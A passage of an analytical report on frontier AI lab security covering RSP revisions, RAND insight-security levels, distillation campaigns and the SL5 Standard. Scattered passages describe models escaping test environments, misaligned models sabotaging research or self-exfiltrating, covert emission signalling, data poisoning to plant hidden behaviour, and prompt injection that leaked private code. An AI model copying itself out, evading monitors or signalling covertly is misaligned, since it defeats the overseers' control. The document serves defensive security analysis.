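| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced detailed ASL-3 controls with an overall standard; dropped protection against distillation from ASL-2 |
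| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Kept ASL-3 for existing models; separated the company's own plans from recommendations to the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated research |

The 2024 rewrite also narrowed the subject from "containment" to security. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that "containment" was meant to cover a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as a person stealing it, although it hardly covered self-copying at ASL-3. Two years later, models had reached the internet from test environments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and "containment" now looks like the better term.

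Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them, but it stopped defining future levels by lists of controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It also dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did.

In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights with security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models cross either of two thresholds. The first covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to meet SL4 itself at either threshold. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3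 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans experimental security projects and close monitoring of its internal AI development.

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research would also cover the powerful insiders that ASL-3 excludes. A developer would have to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could do little to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic says controls should restrain the chief executive too. This describes the danger much better than ASL-3 does, but Anthropic presents it as an aim for the industry.

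Anthropic would still delay development in some cases, for instance if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It must therefore assess its competitors' progress and safeguards as well as its own model. In 2023, the decision was supposed to depend only on whether a model had crossed a threshold and on the company's own safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

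The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI releases it. One that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

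For a security team, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI already requires appropriate security controls during development at High. This order is sensible because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist, while protections against misuse by customers aren't needed until the model has customers.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of significant software flaws. It can reach Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks. OpenAI had not defined the safeguards for Critical when it published the framework, so it wrote that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had defined them. It later had to decide what this rule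 meant for its Astra models.

OpenAI also recognised that a model skilled at hacking might attack the lab itself. It warned that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use of any model that reaches the High cyber threshold.

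OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document that accompanies the older framework, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sorts models into tiers, and the top two cyber tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical. OpenAI says there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI also lists encryption, access logs and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights.

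Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and ties them to RAND's scale. The three companies differ most in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

| Company | Ability | Security response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research | Experimental projects and monitoring; about SL4 recommended for the industry |
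| OpenAI | High in any of the three areas | Controls that meet its High standard |
| OpenAI | Critical in any of the three areas | Halt development until it has defined sufficient controls |
| Google DeepMind | Greatly assisting cyberattacks | About SL2 recommended |
| Google DeepMind | Automating AI research | About SL4 recommended, if the whole industry does the same |

OpenAI's rule for Critical is the strictest on paper. Anthropic has moved towards Google DeepMind's position, in which the strongest security depends on what others do. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no threshold for hacking itself in its current RSP, so a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview does not require stronger security for that reason alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber risks out of its main threat models. The omission is hard to justify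 for a company that has to defend its own network.

### Grading the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, examined twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. They scored each framework on every criterion and recorded quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

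Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the AI company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. Competitors had therefore already promised much of what each framework lacked, so the low marks do not come only from an unrealistic standard.

Under the benchmark, when a model reaches a stated level on a test, its safeguards must also reach a stated, measurable level, and the company must pause if they cannot. SaferAI found that companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, and often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. It concluded that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. ASL-3 has the same weakness, because "highly protected" and "most attackers" leave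 unclear how likely a theft is allowed to be and who decides whether the company has met the standard.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their actual security, so a company with a detailed framework that nobody followed would do well. SaferAI acknowledges that its scoring involved judgement and that it checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were. Its grade for Anthropic predates version 3.0, so it is weak evidence about the current policy.

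### The case for flexibility

Companies have good reasons not to specify every detail. In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic had to test its models every three months. It found that staff were repeating tests to meet the schedule when they should have been improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. It also found that detailed testing methods went out of date as research advanced. A list of security controls goes out of date in the same way, as RAND's 21-day limit for installing updates shows.

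Explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also argued that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. It added in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose, and it was at least more honest to admit that it could not promise to meet them.

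Critics reply that a company can use such arguments to excuse almost any decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, since Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. In August, he expected labs to reword a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that the wording had missed. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had both made seemingly good release decisions so far.

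The first argument for flexibility is stronger than the second. New attacks are a good reason to change the controls, but not to change which attackers the controls must stop. A company could promise that criminal gangs and its own employees will be very unlikely to steal a certain kind of model, let outside testers check this, and leave its security team free to choose the means. The ASL-3 standard of 2024 and 2025 came fairly close to this, except that it excluded employees. The competition argument applies to commitments that would stop a company from developing models, but it is not a reason to leave the goal vague when the company can meet it.

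### Can tests and controls keep up?

Anthropic's experience suggests that measuring a model's abilities is harder than its 2023 policy assumed. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but says the results were still ambiguous and that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

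Tests of models' ability to do AI research have had similar problems. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier research threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that by August the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to separate them. The current threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. A company can confirm this only after some of that progress has happened, when the models responsible have already been on its research cluster for some time.

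Even a well-designed test can give a falsely low result. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. But an attacker with stolen weights would have time to use those techniques, so a test that omits them underestimates what the attacker could gain.

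Security controls also take longer to build than models. Anthropic first defined ASL-3 in September 2023, published a detailed plan for its security controls in October 2024 and activated the standard in May 2025. Anthropic was ready when Opus 4 appeared because it had started work well before any model needed the protection. Even so, its report listed exceptions and bypasses that staff had to remove from the new controls.

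Gaps in ASL-3's deployment safeguards can persist after Anthropic activates the standard. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse did not involve theft of weights, but a company that can overlook a missing filter on that scale could also overlook a cluster without an egress limit. Declaring a standard is therefore weak evidence that every system meets it.

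Anthropic has less time to prepare for the next threshold. In its safety roadmap, it considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by the time such systems arrive, but if they arrive in early 2027, many of the security improvements may be unfinished.

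Work on isolated networks has already competed with that hardening for staff. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of the isolation work by four and a half months to concentrate on the broader hardening, and doubted that isolation was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that such environments would need. The delay to its next training run, which Amodei announced in November, gives the security team at least six more weeks.

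## Protecting know-how: what can leak without the weights

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and RAND's original five levels cover only the theft of model weights. A rival with its own chips and engineers doesn't need the weights if it learns how the lab made them. In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole proprietary information about how the company develops its technology, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner leads a security policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

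RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is about protecting this kind of knowledge. An insight might be a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both the idea and the code that implements it as insights, but exclude weights, raw data, computing power and anything already public.

Such insights are valuable. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a method that halves a lab's computing needs is worth about eight months of the field's progress, and one that saves 20 per cent is worth about two and a half.

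### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

Someone who steals an insight instead of weights still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model, but can use the insight in every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained an advantage that grew with each new model.

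Many of the controls described so far rely on weights being large. Under an egress limit of ten kilobytes a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about three years, but sending a 200-character description of a training trick would take a fiftieth of a second. An employee could also describe the trick over the phone. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in several people's memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

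Even the most valuable insights can be hard to defend. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. The defender's main advantage is that insights lose value over time. Some give a lab an edge for only a few weeks before the field moves on or another lab has the same idea, though others stay valuable for years.

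### How RAND drew up the new levels

The researchers compiled 44 attack methods, 38 of them carried over from the earlier report. The six new ones matter mainly when the target is an idea:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a recorder inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- drawing an employee out in conversation
- getting information from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets on a signal

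The 20 workshop participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned the answers into five-point scores and adjusted the security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong. A high score means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it was likely to succeed. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, against four each in security engineering and security leadership. The group was well placed to judge attacks, but less so to judge how much a defence would slow researchers down.

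The participants worried most about attacks that work through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the protections for weights at the same level. The table shows the main additions.

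| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Who may know what | Other additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No new rule | Software that detects intruders on networks and important computers |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted disks, exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, codewords and their own non-disclosure agreements | No personal devices for AI research, screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
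| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups | Encryption separates the compartments; the most sensitive insights require two people | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, reviews of publications |
| ISL5 | The most capable states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work on insights, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

ISL1 and ISL2 should place little burden on a lab. ISL3 would place a noticeable one, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works and might require government help, and some of the buildings and vetting programmes would take years to set up. A lab that thinks attackers mainly want the weights could protect them at the fourth level and its insights at ISL2.

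### Why the framework is descriptive

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably need to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker. They do not say which insights a lab should protect, mainly because secrecy is not always good for society. A technique that improves medical reasoning has very different effects from one that makes weapons easier to build. The right choice also depends on how soon somebody else will discover the same thing, and it may change as models become more capable.

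They also decline to match specific controls to specific kinds of insight. A training recipe can leak from a code repository, a document or a conversation, so a control that covers only one of these could give false confidence.

This restraint is reasonable, but it leaves the security manager with perhaps the hardest decision, which is how to pick out the important ideas from everything a research department is working on. The security team cannot do that without the researchers, and the choice often has to be made before anyone knows which ideas will succeed.

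### Compartments and need-to-know rules

A compartment is a set of documents, systems and people closed to the rest of the company. It protects a secret largely by limiting how many people know it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 400 people know it, the chance of a leak within the year is 98 per cent. With 40 people it is 33 per cent, and with ten it is about 10 per cent. If the secret will be out of date in six months, the chance that one of the 40 leaks it before then is 18 per cent. The real rates are unknown, but a lab has much more control over how many people know a secret than over how honest each of them is.

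At ISL2, staff follow need-to-know mostly by habit. From ISL3, the lab's computers enforce it, because a written rule does little if everyone can open the same code repository, as was largely the case at OpenAI.

AI assistants can also leak information between compartments. If a programming assistant can read all of a company's code, its suggestions may reveal a method from a project its user is not allowed to see. In 2025, researchers showed that planted instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, leak code from private repositories. RAND's ISL4 bans assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. A frontier lab can meet this requirement more easily than most companies because it can run its own model internally, but the internal assistant should still have access only to what its user may see.

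### Hiring and departures

A hostile state can train someone to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include screening of new hires at ISL3, but concede that planted employees are difficult to detect even at ISL4. The main protection at that level is that no single employee can access a complete set of insights.

Honest employees are a risk too. AI researchers tend to discuss their work openly, and a stranger at a conference can draw them out with questions that sound like ordinary professional interest. According to Toner, secrets often move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. Some leavers may not realise that a method they know is proprietary. The lab can close their accounts, remind them of their non-disclosure agreements and explain what they may not share. But it can't make them forget what they know, so limiting what they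 learn while they work there is more effective.

### Two insider cases

In January 2026, former Google engineer Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. The court found him guilty of systematically taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while he worked at the company in 2022 and 2023. A 2025 indictment had alleged that he uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite that indictment, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees.

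An OpenAI engineer was accused in October 2026 of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The allegations are still unproven, and he has pleaded not guilty. A recorder can capture plans and ideas as people discuss them, though it is useless for stealing weights. In its added measures for protecting insights, RAND first bans outside devices from secure research areas at ISL4, although ISL3 is meant to stop insiders. Even that ban might not cover an executive conference room.

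Ding copied files in bulk, which can leave records for investigators to find, but an employee who memorises one sentence and repeats it at a new job leaves almost none. Court cases therefore probably under-represent the most typical leaks of algorithmic insights.

### Distillation: copying from outside

A rival can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. A competitor that distills a lab's model to build a rival product breaches the lab's terms of service.

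Three Chinese labs made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax made more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not much for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. It found shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many variations on the same prompt. It traced some accounts to specific researchers through request metadata.

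Anthropic responded with automatic detectors, stricter checks on the account types the labs had exploited most, and warnings to other AI companies and cloud providers. Banning accounts had limited effect because the labs bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

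The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 had a narrower target, the model's protected reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. This reasoning is the internal record the model produces while working through a task. OpenAI withholds it from customers because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it and write it out in another, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. They did not have to break the encryption or enter a database.

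OpenAI first saw signs of the campaign on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on prompts per account would have caught almost nobody. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation. The company banned accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users decrypt reasoning in a different conversation. It said people working for Moonshot AI were behind a core part of the activity, but Johnson notes it published no evidence for this. Three US agencies had already accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation on 8 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

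In November, OpenAI described further defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its software now discards protected reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, and checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions a model sends to other programs. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). Attackers may find methods that OpenAI did not test, so the company still has to hunt for suspicious accounts. It bans thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

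### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation can transfer some of a model's skills, and the model's reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI trained student models on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or summaries of it. O'Shei reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work.

But a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, as Toner stresses. Distillation mainly supplies training data, which lets the developer shorten or skip some stages of its own work. The result depends partly on how many answers the developer collects and how much computing power it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The copy may also lack the original model's safety measures. The developer doesn't learn how the lab trained the original, so it has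 to collect answers again from each new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

People disagree about how much distillation matters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it a strategic vulnerability for the United States, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend on it "in significant part". Toner thinks the public evidence does not show how large its role is, and doubts that it is the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Her view fits the evidence better. The millions of exchanges show that the labs found distillation worthwhile, but not how much it improved their models. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to stress the threat. Toner advises against letting work on distillation draw resources away from defences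 against break-ins and insiders.

### What secrecy costs

The main objection to protecting insights is that it harms research, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas and strict compartments make that difficult. RAND's experts largely agreed that strong measures were needed to defend against states and would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure the lost productivity, so their report cannot resolve the disagreement.

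Strict rules could also drive staff away. A researcher who cannot travel freely, work from home or publish without a review may prefer another employer. People who leave take their knowledge with them, so overly strict rules could cause some of the leaks they were meant to prevent.

Protecting know-how can also harm people outside the lab. Customers use a model's visible reasoning to notice when an AI agent goes wrong, and O'Shei argues that hiding it lets a faulty process run longer before anyone stops it. Publication reviews could stop employees from warning the public about a danger. RAND's ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but Toner points out that existing US law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous AI project may be legal.

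Toner thinks labs can have both security and scrutiny. The public and governments mainly need test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its safeguards are sufficient, and data on how far AI is automating its research. Little of this would reveal a training method. An independent auditor could review sensitive details inside the lab under a non-disclosure agreement. These measures answer much of the objection about scrutiny, but not O'Shei's objection, because the reasoning that helps customers supervise a model is also what distillers want.

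Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting a few decisive insights may not be enough, because important ideas are often small and spread easily. A lab may also recognise a decisive idea only after an experiment succeeds, when dozens of people already know about it. Both problems weaken the usual reply to the objection about research, which is that a lab can keep those few insights secret without restricting everyone else.

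The reply works better for the expensive measures than for the basic ones. ISL2 is cheap enough to apply to all research, and it closes many gaps that amateurs could exploit. A lab could then reserve formal compartments for its most promising projects and set them up when the work begins, rather than waiting for proof that an idea matters. It could also give each compartment an end date. If competitors are likely to catch up within six months, two-year restrictions would burden researchers long after the secret had lost most of its value.

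## The SL5 Standard: building now for attacks by states

A lab can restrict access to a training recipe within days, but a data centre meant to withstand a foreign intelligence service takes years to build. Security assessments have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Another summary, *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), puts them at SL3 or slightly below. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3. Both have spent heavily on security since 2024, but apparently this has not taken them past that level.

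The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out what a lab has to start now to close the rest of the gap, so that it can choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029. SL5 means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard is a first draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and released as a paper in May.

### An option with a deadline

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that wrote the standard. It began in March 2025, and Thiergart said it had around 40 people that May. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier labs, and a separate track of industry security leaders gave advice. The standard's acknowledgements list Jason Clinton of Anthropic, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though the people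 thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to run at that level today. Its mission page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a range of three to six months. This approach suits companies that fear losing research speed, because the daily restrictions begin only on activation. But a lab has to pay for the buildings and chips beforehand, and may never use the protection.

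### Why buildings and chips come first

The draft concentrates on things a lab can't do quickly: constructing secure buildings, obtaining chips with the right security features, and developing skills such as vetting staff. SL5 would need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security government standards. Later versions are meant to map these.

Chips may set the earliest deadline. A manufacturer has to design security features into a chip before tapeout, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. Suppose a lab wants SL5 in force at the start of 2029, a new chip takes two years from design to delivery, and activation takes six months. The chips then have to be in place by mid-2028, so the lab must agree on their features by mid-2026. If the chip takes three years, that deadline moves back to mid-2025.

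Capability thresholds are a poor trigger for security work that takes this long. Even for ASL-3, Anthropic had to start before any model needed the protection. For SL5, a lab would have to commit money several model generations ahead, before the models it would test exist.

To save time, the task force built on existing US government standards. The standard's main text is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay adds requirements to a catalogue without replacing it, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The SL5 overlay covers 43 controls.

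| Standard | Subject | How SL5 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | General security controls | Adds guidance to 43 controls |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for top intelligence secrets | Lets the company's own security chief approve the rooms |
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Signals that leak from equipment | Builds countermeasures into the rooms |
| NSA 94-106 | Shielded enclosures | Applies the specification to server racks |
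| CNSSI 7003 | Physically protected cables | Extends the protection to encrypted traffic |
| FIPS 140-3 | Encryption devices | Requires at least Level 3 between sites |
| NIST SP 800-161 | Suppliers | Applies the guidance directly |

Government rules rely on government inspectors and security clearances, which a private company doesn't have. The task force replaces these with the company's own approval and vetting, but asks whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Without an outside check, a lab under pressure to open a new cluster would judge its own readiness.

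### The attacker and what it wants

The standard assumes an attacker at the level RAND calls OC5, with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research. The task force argues that a model at that stage is worth more for the research it does inside the lab than for what customers pay to use it. A rival state might want to steal the model or stop the lab from benefiting from it.

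The standard therefore covers sabotage as well as theft, which RAND's original scale did not. It aims to stop attackers from copying, altering or disabling four kinds of asset:

- covered models, which are those the lab itself decides need SL5
- research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to plant hidden behaviour
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation

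Letting the lab decide which models are covered means it could build the whole system and then put its best model somewhere else. The companies' own safety frameworks have the same gap.

The task force treats a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider. This version contains no measures specific to that threat, because many of the defences against states also work against it. But a model that does the lab's research also writes code that people will approve and run, and physical defences don't protect against bad code that a reviewer has accepted. Leaving these measures for a later version was easier to justify in March 2026 than after that summer's escapes from test environments.

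### Network: a second wall around the weights

Under the standard, a lab puts all work on covered models on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. This SL5 Network can extend over several sites, including ordinary research offices if the lab rebuilds them to the same specification. The network contains the Weight Enclaves, further isolated areas for the machines that work directly with the weights. The lab trains, fine-tunes and runs the model in these enclaves, and studies its inner workings there. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

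Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This is the egress limit discussed earlier, enforced by a physical device instead of software. It is the strongest part of the design because it still works if the lab never notices the intruder. The task force gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. It also says the cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If labs learn to put the same abilities into much smaller models, they will have to lower the cap or find another defence.

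The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 Network, so the task force's design fits a model that a lab keeps for its own research or has not yet released. A lab that sold access to a covered model would have to run another copy elsewhere, and a thief would presumably go after that copy. RAND's description of SL5, by contrast, allowed for weights in production, inside tamper-proof hardware.

### Machines: chips that do not trust their computer

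AI chips, called accelerators, sit inside ordinary host computers. The standard calls for a strict form of the confidential computing that RAND proposed for SL4, in which the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can access. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host can access it. Accelerators also encrypt what they send to each other and run only code with an approved cryptographic signature.

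Each chip leaves the factory with a secret identity key. The chip uses this key to prove to another machine which chip it is and what built-in software it is running, a process called attestation. The lab can then refuse to send weights to a chip that fails the check.

Chips on the market do not yet do all this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Current chips also lack protection against composition attacks, in which an attacker leaks data by chaining together operations that are each allowed. A chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the lab could merge operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole, which wouldn't require the chip maker's help but might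 complicate the lab's software. The task force does not know whether either method is practical for training or interpretability research, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

### Buildings: walls, doors and stray signals

Everything on the SL5 Network, including the terminals people work at, has to be in a Red Zone, a room modeled on those where US intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with sound insulation, and it has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Phones, cameras, microphones and wireless equipment stay outside.

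Running computers give off faint electromagnetic signals and leave traces in the power supply, and a well-equipped eavesdropper can recover information from both. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and its countermeasures. The lab shields the whole Red Zone against radio signals and conditions its power. It also puts the racks that process covered models in their own shielded enclosures, which weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The task force adds that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message, so here the standard does address a threat from the model itself.

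According to the task force, a lab concerned only with theft of weights and keys needs a different subset of the intelligence rules from one also concerned with sabotage, stolen research or autonomous models. The task force has not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or just its own rack. Leaving these questions open in a document about construction is expensive, since a lab that guesses too low cannot easily rebuild.

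### People: a private version of security clearance

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

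The task force regards this as the strongest version of government vetting that a private company can manage, but doubts that it is enough. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access, while the attacker may have spent years preparing a candidate. The first of the standard's three main open questions is whether SL5 needs government help with vetting. Such help has become more likely. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of support for AI companies. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a lab can monitor its employees, and the task force has no agreed way to screen foreign nationals to the same standard.

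### Suppliers: hardware and data

The lab keeps a list of equipment suppliers ranked by importance and extends its security terms to their subcontractors. It inspects critical hardware for tampering, using X-rays if necessary. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to check that the security features work.

Less conventionally, the task force treats data as a supply that someone could poison. Training text, code and images from outside first enter a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Software screens them for hidden attacks, such as examples meant to teach a model a secret behaviour, and people review what the software flags. The lab records which version of the detector checked each item, so it can rescan old data when detectors improve.

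This is probably the weakest part of the design. The task force concedes that no available detector works reliably against a sophisticated attacker, and lists this as the second of its main open questions. An air gap does little against an attack that the lab itself brings inside. A lab could reduce the risk by admitting less outside data, but each new model would then miss some of what people outside the lab had learned since the last one.

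### Moving a checkpoint between two sites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, which labs make regularly during training. Suppose a lab has trained the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples at one site and wants to test a new checkpoint at another. Today an engineer might start the transfer with one command. Under the standard, the transfer would go roughly like this.

Two people must authorise the operation, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system can enforce this by giving each of them only part of the key. The program that makes the copy must already have passed testing and been signed, because nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave.

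The checkpoint can't travel over the network because the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires anything above the outbound limit to go by encrypted physical media. RAND suggested a limit for SL4 of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, at which the transfer would take 20 years. Instead, two authorised people go through the mantrap without their phones, copy the encrypted checkpoint to a drive and take it out. The standard calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the journey but does not define them. A sensible lab would at least send the key separately from the drive.

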